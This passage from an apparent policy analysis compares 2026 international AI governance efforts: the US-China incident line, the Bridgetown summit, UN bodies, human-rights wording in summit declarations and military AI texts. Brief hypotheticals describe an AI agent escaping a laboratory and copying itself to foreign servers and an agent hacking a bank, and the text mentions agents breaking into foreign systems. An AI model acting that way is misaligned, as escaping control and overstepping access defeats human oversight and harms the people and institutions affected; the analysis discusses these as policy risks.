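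Officials could also disagree about who should have "human control." An American official might take it to mean that a company's engineers can switch a model off, while a Chinese official might think it also requires that the state can order them to.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed on 20 September 2026 to set up a formal dialogue on AI and an "incident line" for sharing news of safety incidents. Bessent said the two sides would then discuss protocols and try to agree on the leading dangers, "whether it's uncontrollable agents, whether it's non-state actors, and cyber non-state actors". His list includes loss of control and misuse by private groups but omits misuse by either government, the issue on which the two sides trust each other least.

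Trump and Xi endorsed the channel that week. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported Bessent's announcement that the dialogue had begun. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article still used the term "artificial intelligence".

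Bessent was more specific the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first referred to "any military decisions" and later in the interview to a "major military operation", which would cover far fewer cases.

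| Date in 2026 | Occasion | Terms | Who described them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Talks between Bessent and He Lifeng | Formal dialogue, incident line, later work on protocols and a shared list of dangers | Bessent |
| 24 September | Trump and Xi in Washington | AI safety channel; the name "super intelligence" | White House |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | More communication on safety risks; AI to stay under human control | Xi |
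| 19 November | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | No major military operation without a human involved | Bessent |

The incident line's value depends on details that neither government has published. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview after Shenzhen does not mention a protocol either.

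Suppose an agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory on a Saturday night and starts copying itself to servers in Singapore and California. For the line to help, the laboratory has to notice the escape and tell the Chinese government. An official then has to decide that the incident is serious enough to report, although no threshold exists. An American official has to be on duty, believe the message and know whom to call. Singapore gets no warning unless China or the United States chooses to send one.

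Governments dealt with a similar problem after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Within five months they adopted a convention that requires a state to notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, any country that a nuclear accident may affect. The convention leaves each government in charge of its own reactors, which shows that states can accept a duty to warn others without accepting a foreign regulator. However, neighbours can easily detect radioactive fallout, so concealing a nuclear accident is less tempting than concealing an AI incident would be.

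Rivalry also limits what the two sides will tell each other, because a useful warning about a model may reveal what the model can do. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, but in the same interview he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said American laboratories had to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

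### Exclusion from AI as a danger

Many governments object to a channel between only two countries because they fear that a few rich countries and companies will control AI and the decisions about it. The Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted alongside the Pact for the Future in September 2024, commits members to narrowing digital divides and helping developing countries build AI capacity. In a July 2025 statement from Rio de Janeiro, the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for a central UN role and fairer access to AI. G20 leaders supported an AI initiative for Africa at their November 2025 summit in Johannesburg, which the United States boycotted.

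These texts list unequal access among the problems that international cooperation should solve. Missing out on a useful technology is usually a lost benefit rather than a risk in the same sense as a pandemic or a rogue agent, and a reader who counts both as "AI risk" will misjudge how worried a government is about catastrophe.

In some cases, though, exclusion makes AI less safe. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* quotes Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel, as saying that models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A test in English could miss a dangerous answer in Yoruba. Responding to incidents is also harder in poor countries. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures from Gill, the UN technology envoy, reported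 by Mediafax. Gill also told Goldberg that any AI system, not only a frontier model, can cause harm where safeguards are poor or its users do not understand local conditions.

Better access creates risks, because a country that receives powerful models has to keep them away from criminals. This is a reason to fund testing and response teams as well as computing power, as the hosts of the Bridgetown summit also proposed.

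All sides use the exclusion argument, so it does not settle who should have authority. Kratsios used it in New Delhi to criticise the focus on safety, and offered volunteers from a new "Tech Prosperity Corps" to help countries adopt American technology. China offers a new organisation and opposes technological barriers. The UN wants a fund and shared rules. A government that accepts the American offer gets equipment sooner but depends on American suppliers. If it waits for the UN instead, it may have a say in the rules but no technology to use.

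### The call from Bridgetown

The UN and Barbados held their Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, with over 250 participants. One session was about managing risk across borders and another about access and the representation of languages and cultures. As planned, the summit ended without a negotiated text, and the hosts issued their own *Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity*.

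Secretary-General António Guterres described his central request in two ways that day. He told the conference that member states should develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the close, he told reporters that he was calling for states "to begin discussions" on such a framework, dpa-AFX reports. A government could satisfy the second request by holding one meeting, without producing the finished text that the first requires.

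The proposed framework would include coordinated testing, common safeguards, minimum transparency requirements, and independent evaluation of frontier models. Governments would also share reports of serious incidents and near misses. According to WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, Guterres wanted national approaches made compatible by shared terms and comparable tests, rather than a single approach for every country.

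The details Gill gave Goldberg show how this might work. A health ministry that wants to use a foreign AI model in its hospitals could start with test results in a format it recognises, then have its own experts test the model in local languages. If the model gave patients dangerous advice, the ministry would report this so that other countries could check their hospitals. It might insure against the remaining risk, or train staff to cope when the system fails. In this example, the ministry makes every decision, using information that comes mostly from the international framework.

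Such an arrangement would fit much of what Kratsios has asked for. The difficulty is what "independent and credible oversight" means. The United States and China might accept evaluators that each government appoints at home, but both would probably refuse international staff who can enter a laboratory and publish what they find. The reported wording leaves open which is meant, which may have been deliberate because the appeal was addressed to every state.

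Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted a remedy that needs no global body. She thought that if a laboratory's agent hacked a Barbadian bank, the laboratory should have to pay, and that a government should be able to cut off a model at once. She wanted this right to be a condition of purchase, according to Berliner Zeitung. A buyer can only get such terms if the seller wants the sale enough, and a company could easily do without Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people. A common contract for the whole Caribbean would give it more bargaining power. In a video message, President Macron of France suggested making agreement to the Paris Call's principles a condition for access to markets. Unlike Barbados, the EU could do that by itself.

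Guterres and Mottley saw the main conflict as one between public authorities and private companies, rather than between national governments and global bodies. Guterres said that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and that institutions from the 1940s, including the UN, were not equipped for this. Mottley said that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in such concentrated power. Sam Altman of OpenAI had made a similar point to the Security Council in September, saying that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. If they are right, a government that rejects international rules and passes none of its own leaves those decisions to the companies.

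The hosts also asked for money. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models, so that countries could share a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges. That is less than half a per cent of the nearly $700 billion that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026, by Kratsios's figures. Berliner Zeitung found no named donors in the call, and no evidence of support from Washington or Beijing.

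### What the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue can do

The UN already has two institutions for AI that came out of the Global Digital Compact. One, a scientific panel, assesses evidence on non-military AI and reports to governments. Its reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing any. The panel has no inspectors and can't compel a company to hand over data.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and other participants discuss the safety of AI systems, gaps in capacity, the compatibility of national rules, and social and economic effects (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). The first opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Delegates can compare policies and prepare agreements there, but they can't impose a rule on a state that objects.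 Gill said in 2025 that regulation "stays where regulation can be done in sovereign jurisdictions" and that the UN's new bodies would only provide platforms for cooperation.

These institutions therefore do not have the centralised control that American officials have warned about, but they might lead to it. The UN's panel on climate change published its first report in 1990, and governments had signed a climate convention by the middle of 1992. A government that wants no treaty on AI has some reason to be wary of a scientific panel with an annual political meeting attached, even if neither can make rules.

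The Dialogue's strongest claim to authority is its membership, since most AI summits have been by invitation. Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in a discussion of AI governance before. He must have been counting only certain meetings, because his figure would leave 82 of the UN's 193 members with earlier experience, and 87 countries had already endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

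### APEC, the G20 and Britain's plan for 2027

The latest joint text signed by both powers shows how little they can agree on in a larger group. Leaders of the 21 economies in APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, with China as chair. Observers had expected China to promote AI regulation. But on that subject the leaders only commended APEC's efforts to advance discussions, such as its existing AI initiative, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). In that initiative, which runs from 2026 to 2030, APEC leaders described AI as a source of growth, innovation and higher living standards.

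*APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, reported that the economies intended to work together against the criminal use of AI. That is firmer than the passage it quotes from the Shenzhen text, which only encourages economies to address risks such as "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes" and does not name AI. According to APEC (2026), an APEC forum on AI earlier in the year put "promoting the secure development and deployment of AI" first among four areas for cooperation, but the other three were about adoption, innovation and wider participation.

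The G20 had not produced a leaders' text for 2026 by late November because its Miami summit had not yet taken place. At a meeting of commerce ministers in North Carolina on 1 September, the United States, which holds the G20 presidency, pressed members to avoid new rules for AI, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). The article noted that this position largely matches what the biggest AI companies want. A strong statement on AI from the Miami summit would be surprising.

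Britain takes over the presidency for 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would put AI at the centre of its term, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes for a compact on human control at the Manchester summit late that year. Before then, the Global Dialogue meets in New York in May, and Switzerland hosts the next AI summit in June.

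The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement. Its members include the United States, China, India, the EU and the African Union, so an agreement would cover nearly all frontier development. But it has no permanent secretariat and no power to make law, and its leaders adopt statements by consensus. Barbados and most other small states have no seat of their own, so a Manchester compact could repeat the exclusion they complained about in Bridgetown.

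Burnham would need a text that Washington accepts, and a duty to warn other countries about serious incidents looks the most promising. The Trump administration has already agreed to an incident line with China, and the Call for Control and the Paris Call both support sharing such reports. Extending the practice to the G20 would not give any international body authority over an American company, but the members would have to agree on what counts as serious. Neither the ministers in Seoul nor the negotiators of the US–China channel have done so in public.

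## Human rights commitments compared

Governments that disagree about who should regulate AI have often signed statements containing the same human rights commitments, partly because many of these commitments require very little of them. International human rights law, the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect and protect individual rights, applies to a government's use of AI whether or not a summit statement mentions it. Governments can restate these duties in a summit statement, but they need a binding instrument, such as a treaty, to add to them.

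### Four levels of commitment

Clauses on rights fall into four levels, from weakest to strongest:

1. General values. Governments want AI to be "human-centric", responsible or for the good of all.
2. A mention of human rights. Governments name human rights as something to protect, without referring to the law.
3. A reference to existing legal duties. Governments affirm that the development or use of AI has to comply with international law, or with human rights law in particular.
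4. A new binding duty. A state accepts an obligation it did not have before, such as assessing an AI system's effect on people's rights.

Suppose police use facial recognition to identify everyone at a peaceful demonstration. A minister can call the system human-centric because it helps catch criminals. The word "human" can refer to the public as a whole as easily as to the person being filmed. If the government has signed a sentence that mentions human rights, a demonstrator can quote it, but the minister can reply that the same sentence mentions safety.

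A reference to human rights law narrows a dispute over surveillance to more specific questions. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on such rights, forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy, so a minister in a state that has joined it has to explain why surveillance of a demonstrator is neither. A binding duty to assess the surveillance system and offer a remedy would let the demonstrator request the assessment and file a complaint.

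### The clauses in the summit texts

The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, mentions human rights three times. The governments welcome cooperation meant to protect them, want AI in public services to help people enjoy them, and welcome "the recognition" that the protection of human rights "needs to be addressed". Only the third passage treats AI as a possible threat to rights, and none refers to human rights law. The declaration therefore mentions human rights without making a commitment on them, although the governments go on to affirm that addressing these issues is urgent.

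In the Seoul Declaration, leaders also mention human rights, calling for cooperation to protect "democratic values, the rule of law and human rights, fundamental freedoms and privacy". This is the only mention of human rights in the summit texts that includes democratic values. The larger group of ministers who met the next day, including those of Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, left democracy out of their statement.

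The ministers' wording on rights is nonetheless more exact. In the copy that the Australian Government reprinted, they affirm the importance of acting consistently with international law, "such as" the conventions on chemical and biological weapons "and international human rights law". This comes in the middle of their description of severe risks, immediately after the sentence on weapons. They add "in accordance with each state's obligations", which matters because Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had not joined the Covenant. Signing in Seoul did not bind them to it, though customary rules still applied.

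The Paris Statement of February 2025 refers to rights more often but commits governments to less. It favours an approach that will enable AI to be "human rights based" and underlines "the need for a global reflection" on several questions, including respect for human rights law and for humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Ministers in Seoul had gone further by affirming the importance of acting consistently with human rights law. The Paris Statement also omits privacy, although it covers gender equality, consumer protection and intellectual property.

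The New Delhi Declaration doesn't contain the word "rights", and "human" occurs only in "human capital" and "human resource development". The signers appeal instead to general values, wanting AI to serve humanity and citing a maxim about welfare and happiness for all. They promise to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty", and a charter on access to AI resources is to respect "national laws". The copy from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund. The earlier list of 89 in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) doesn't include Colombia, Costa Rica or Guatemala.

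The two joint texts of autumn 2026 on human control contain no human rights clause. The Call for Control, as published by the President of Finland, states that AI "must be developed and used in line with international law". This refers to existing legal duties, and "must" is firmer than any wording on rights in the Paris Statement. International law includes human rights treaties, but also rules on trade, the use of force and respect for other states' territory. AI agents had broken into foreign computer systems that summer, so a signer could plausibly say it had mainly meant the rules on territory.

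The Dutch government's copy of the Paris Call mentions neither human rights nor international law. It omits the sentence on the law that appears in the Call for Control. The signers want AI to be "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", a statement of general values. Their promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation would help some people speak freely, but they justify it by the need to report systemic risks.

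Some of the signers are companies, which may partly explain this, since human rights treaties bind states. But the signers could have cited the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies are also expected to respect rights. The omission could matter because a developer looking for users who want help with a weapon has to examine private conversations. The signers want companies and governments to share early signs of serious harm, but they set no limit on the personal data such reports might include, so any limit would have to come from national privacy laws.

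| Text | Wording on rights | Level | Privacy named? | Gravest danger named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Protection of human rights "needs to be addressed" | Mention of human rights | Yes | "Catastrophic" harm |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Cooperation to protect and promote human rights | Mention of human rights | Yes | A "broad range of risks" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Acting consistently with "international human rights law" | Reference to existing duties | Yes | "Severe risks" from help with weapons and evasion of oversight |
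| Paris Statement, February 2025 | "Global reflection" on questions including respect for human rights law | Reference to existing duties, as a topic for discussion | No | Risks to "information integrity" |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | None | General values | No | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | "In line with international law" | Reference to existing duties, without naming human rights | No | "Serious risks to safety and security" |
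| Paris Call, November 2026 | None | General values | No | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; loss of control |

### Two General Assembly resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly dealt with rights in more detail than any summit did. On 21 March 2024, it adopted *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) as Resolution 78/265. The United States proposed it, and the draft of 11 March lists 55 sponsors, including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa but not China or India. By the time of adoption, China and 122 other countries had co-sponsored it, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

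The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that all 193 members had "chosen to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us".

In paragraph 5, the member states emphasise that human rights must be "respected, protected and promoted" throughout an AI system's life cycle. They call on every state to "refrain from or cease the use" of two kinds of system, the first being any that is "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". This test covers few systems, because nearly every technology has some lawful use. A government could defend a facial recognition system by pointing out that the same software can check passports at an airport.

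The other kind is a system that poses "undue risks" to people's enjoyment of their rights, especially people in vulnerable situations. That could cover the cameras at the demonstration, but the resolution doesn't assign anyone to decide which risks are undue. The phrase "calls upon" also makes this a recommendation. Even so, the summit texts contain no request that a government stop using a system because of its effect on rights.

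Later in the resolution, the members encourage practical safeguards:

- notice and an explanation for people affected by automated decisions;
- human review, or effective redress for those whom a decision has harmed;
- assessments of a system's potential impact on human rights;
- protection of personal data, including during testing.

They encourage these "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities, so a government can choose among them. They also recognise in the preamble that badly designed or malicious AI could undermine the right to be free from unlawful or arbitrary interference with one's privacy.

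The second resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), or Resolution 78/311, dates from 1 July 2024. It concerns capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and money to develop and use AI. China introduced the resolution, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024). Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reports that it had over 140 co-sponsors and was adopted unanimously.

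The Chinese resolution reaffirms Resolution 78/265 near its beginning. It states that human rights and fundamental freedoms "must be respected" and encourages states to build AI into their development plans "in full respect, promotion and protection of human rights". It also calls for proactive measures against racism and algorithmic bias. But it doesn't call on anyone to stop using a harmful system, and it doesn't mention privacy.

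Development is prominent in the American text as well as the Chinese one, so it would be wrong to describe the first as being about rights and the second as being about development. In both, members first resolve to bridge the digital divides "between and within countries". The American resolution has "sustainable development" in its title and puts four paragraphs on development before the one on rights.

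The two resolutions differ more clearly in who owes something to whom. Under paragraph 5 of the American resolution, a government has to consider the people its AI systems affect. Most of the requests in the Chinese resolution concern what richer states should do for poorer ones. It provides that states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in AI and calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", probably a reference to American limits on chip exports. A government could meet many of these requests while using AI to watch its own citizens closely, though it would still have to explain how that was compatible with the resolution's two passages on human rights.

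The Assembly limited both resolutions to non-military AI, and both refer to existing legal duties.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. According to the Council of Europe, its members began studying a possible AI agreement in 2019, and a committee began drafting the text in 2022. The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, took part in the work, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The resulting Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

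The convention is at the highest of the four levels, and its usual verb is "shall". In the text published by the Council of Europe, each party "shall apply" it to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working for them. Parties must protect privacy and personal data, give people whose rights an AI system has violated an effective remedy, assess risks to rights, and consider whether to ban some uses. They must also prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions. The convention adds duties about how a state must protect existing human rights when it uses AI, but it doesn't create new rights.

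The convention is less strict about other private companies. A party must address the risks they create, but it can either apply the convention's principles to them or take other measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that Norway will apply the principles to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". Most signatories haven't yet declared their choice and can wait until they ratify.

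National security is the largest exemption. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law. National defence is outside the convention. An intelligence agency that searches phone records with AI might therefore be exempt from the new duties to assess risks and provide remedies, but it would still have its older duty to respect privacy. The government also first judges whether an activity protects national security, so it may be tempted to define the term broadly.

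Two years after opening for signature, the convention was still not in force. By late October 2026 the Dutch database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, including Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and the United States. Only the EU had ratified it, at a ministerial session in Moldova in May 2026, according to CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*. Portfolio's Hungarian analysis *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states.

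If Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States all ratified the convention, it would have the five ratifications it needs, but none of the three that must come from Council of Europe member states. No EU country has signed separately, so unless some do, those three will have to come from signatories such as Britain, Norway and Switzerland.

The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose work Portfolio discusses, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now works mainly as a signal. A government that signs gains a reputation for defending rights and postpones the burden of complying. Signing does have one legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose before ratifying it. This restraint is weak because a government can end the duty by making clear that it does not intend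 to become a party.

Portfolio attributes the delay partly to the ordinary work of ratifying, which can require parliamentary approval, legal reviews and new domestic rules. It also gives a more political reason, that some governments may prefer to leave the convention's general duties vague. Once the convention is in force, its parties will start meeting to interpret it and monitor how it works. These meetings will have no power to punish anyone, but they could gradually settle what the duties require.

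China and India have not signed the convention. This is not evidence that they object to it, because until it enters into force, only Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-member states that helped draft it can join.

### Rights, sovereignty and development

The lists of signatories show little division between governments that name individual rights and governments that speak of sovereignty and development. Of the 58 countries on the Canadian copy of the Paris Statement, which refers to human rights law, 51 also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not. The other seven are Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. Twelve of the 20 states that signed the Council of Europe convention also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and four of the nine that first signed the Paris Call had signed the convention.

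Most governments will sign a text with strong wording on rights and later sign one without it. Like the omission of the word "existential", the omission of rights wording is weak evidence of any one signer's priorities. The texts that a government drafts or sponsors are a better guide.

The United States affirmed individual rights most clearly in 2024, when it led Resolution 78/265 and signed the convention. After Donald Trump returned to office, it refused to sign the Paris Statement. American officials did not publicly cite the statement's human rights clauses as a reason, and the US signature on the convention still stands. But the only AI summit text the Trump administration has signed is the later New Delhi Declaration, which refers to sovereignty but not to rights.

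China's own proposals, such as its Global AI Governance Initiative, give more room to development and sovereignty. But China co-sponsored the American resolution and signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris Statement, so it evidently doesn't object to the words "human rights" in a non-binding text. India also endorsed the Seoul ministers' reference to human rights law, but the declaration of the summit it later hosted contains no such reference.

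The EU and Norway come closest to a consistent position. Both signed the convention on its first day, and the EU has ratified it. But the Call for Control, which the President of the European Commission signed and Norway co-sponsored, does not mention human rights. France also changed its wording. Governments mentioned human rights law at the Paris meeting it hosted in 2025, but not at the one it hosted in 2026.

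### One right and two signatories

The EU and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which welcomes the recognition that "privacy and data protection" needs to be addressed. That clause settles little about how to address it, and the two have different rules on police use of facial recognition.

The EU's AI Act generally bars police from using live facial recognition in public places. It allows exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and locating suspects in serious crimes. Police normally need approval beforehand from a judge or an independent authority, and the country must have passed a law allowing such use. The Act does not cover systems used only for national security.

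China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows cameras and identification equipment in public places where public security requires them, with clear signs. It restricts other uses of the images without the person's consent, but does not require police to get a judge's approval first. Chinese police run very large camera networks. Human rights organisations have documented that authorities in Xinjiang combined cameras, checkpoints and phone data to monitor Uyghurs and other Muslims. The Chinese government defends its measures there as a response to terrorism.

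The EU and China can each claim to have addressed privacy, because each has a law on it. The Bletchley clause doesn't specify whether the threat comes from companies or the state, how much surveillance is too much, or who should check. A reference to human rights law would make the comparison clearer. EU member states have joined both the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights, and individuals can take complaints to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. UN General Assembly Resolution 78/265, which China co-sponsored, refers to arbitrary interference with privacy, but no court can apply it.

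Democracies also differ in how they regulate facial recognition. Britain signed the same Bletchley clause as the EU and China, but its police work under looser rules than those in the EU. Police in London and south Wales use live facial recognition on busy streets. But a member of the public was able to challenge South Wales Police in court, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the force had used the technology unlawfully, partly because individual officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force revised its policies and resumed using the technology.

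### Whether attention to extreme risk displaces rights

Some civil society groups believe that talk of catastrophe crowds out concern for rights, an argument also made around the time of the Bletchley summit. Before the 2025 Paris summit, a coalition including Amnesty International called potential existential risks "a distraction" from harms that AI already causes (European Civic Forum, *Joint statement*, 2025). Portfolio reports that in autumn 2026 some experts similarly said that panic about human extinction was hiding discriminatory algorithms, opaque decisions and misuse of personal data.

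There is no sign in the table that attention to extreme risk displaced human rights in the summit texts. Four texts deal mainly or substantially with the risks of frontier AI: the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the Call for Control and the Paris Call. Two of these name human rights. Of the three that give such risks little or no attention, the Seoul Declaration and the Paris Statement name human rights, and the New Delhi Declaration does not. The Seoul Ministerial Statement refers to human rights law in the same paragraph as biological weapons, while the New Delhi Declaration mentions neither.

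The date of a text predicts whether it names human rights much better than its attention to catastrophe does. All four texts from 2023 to February 2025 name them, and none of the three from 2026 does. Seven texts are too few for a firm conclusion, but a change in the political climate would explain this pattern more easily than attention to catastrophe would. *AI Summit* (2025), by the freedom of expression organisation ARTICLE 19, accused the Paris summit of "paying lip service to human rights" and blamed enthusiasm for AI, investment announcements and a shift towards deregulation. This explanation fits the New Delhi Declaration well, since governments there wrote chiefly about adopting AI.

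It fits the two autumn texts less well, because their signers wanted more oversight of AI companies. The claim about displacement is most plausible for these texts. Finland and Norway could have added the four words "including human rights law" to their sentence on international law. They probably did not omit them for fear of losing signatures, because 19 of the 20 states that signed on the first day, all except Bahrain, had already signed a summit text or treaty that names human rights. The sponsors may have thought that "international law" covered the subject, or they may have been so focused on agents escaping control that they did not think of rights.

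The table also compares only the wording of declarations. A summit could discuss rogue AI for two days and still include a sentence on human rights. Testing the older complaint about officials' time and money would require budgets and meeting agendas, which governments publish less readily than declarations.

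## Humanitarian law, autonomous weapons and nuclear decisions

International humanitarian law governs how wars are fought, while human rights law binds governments at all times. Humanitarian law requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm disproportionate to the military gain, and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Governments have argued for years about what this law requires when AI is used in war, but seldom at the AI summits.

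### Why military AI has meetings of its own

The Paris Statement of February 2025 is the only one of the seven joint texts from Bletchley to the Paris Call that names humanitarian law, and it applies only to civil uses of AI. The other six do not address military uses of AI. The ministers in Seoul discussed weapons only in terms of the help AI could give non-state groups. The hosts in Bridgetown left military AI off the agenda, although UN talks on autonomous weapons had ended in Geneva two days earlier.

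One reason is that another forum already existed. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Different officials also handle the subject, namely defence ministry staff and military lawyers, who are reluctant to describe their systems in front of foreign companies and campaigners.

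Leaving weapons out also makes a text easier to sign. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). The resolution opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and explicitly excludes military uses. A month earlier Russia had voted against negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. Separating the subjects lets a government ask for international cooperation on civil AI and resist it on weapons without contradicting any text it has sponsored.

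Separating civil from military uses is convenient for diplomats but fits the technology less well. A hospital can use a general-purpose model to summarise patients' records, and a defence ministry can use the same model to summarise satellite images of possible targets. A rule limited to civil uses does not cover the ministry's use, although the model has the same weaknesses in both.

### Five texts on military AI

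The main summit series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), met in The Hague in February 2023, Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States announced its own Political Declaration in The Hague and opened a revised version to other states in November 2023. Alongside its AI summit in February 2025, France promoted a declaration on keeping human control of weapons. None of the three REAIM summit documents or the two declarations is legally binding.

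| Text | Clause on the law | Human involvement | Endorsers | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Use in line with international legal obligations | Human oversight, allowing for people's limited time and capacity; humans stay responsible | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Use in armed conflict must accord with humanitarian law | A responsible human chain of command and control | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No |
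| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Use in line with applicable international law, including humanitarian law | "Appropriate human involvement", including measures on judgment and control over force | More than 60 | Yes | No | No |
| Paris declaration on human control of weapons, February 2025 | Use in compliance with humanitarian law | No life-and-death decision by a weapon completely outside human control | About 25, mostly European | No | No | No |
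| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | "Uphold compliance with applicable international law", including humanitarian law | Responsibility stays with people; decision aids "support, not replace" human judgment | 45 by July 2026 | No | No | No |

The clauses on humanitarian law differ less than the lists of endorsers. Every state has joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949, so a government's duties under humanitarian law are the same whether or not it signs one of these texts. In the A Coruña text, REAIM participants "invite" everyone from armies to universities to uphold the law "as required". The verb "invite" would be alarmingly weak if the duty did not already exist.

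In the clauses on procedure, the A Coruña signers ask states to review the legality of new weapons, train operators before they use a system in the field, keep audit trails and report incidents. They also want clear chains of command, so that investigators can find out who was responsible. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians, but without audit trails and incident reports it may be impossible to establish why a system targeted a particular house.

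The A Coruña text is unusually open about extreme risks. Its signers list "miscalculation, bias, loss of control or escalation" among the dangers of military AI, nine months before the Paris Call used the phrase "loss of control". They also ask states to anticipate advances that could outpace methods of checking AI systems, "including Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) or even Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)", terms the Bletchley signers did not use. AGI usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and ASI one that far exceeds them. But the passage on these advances sets no threshold at which states should stop using a system, and its main remedy is better research and testing.

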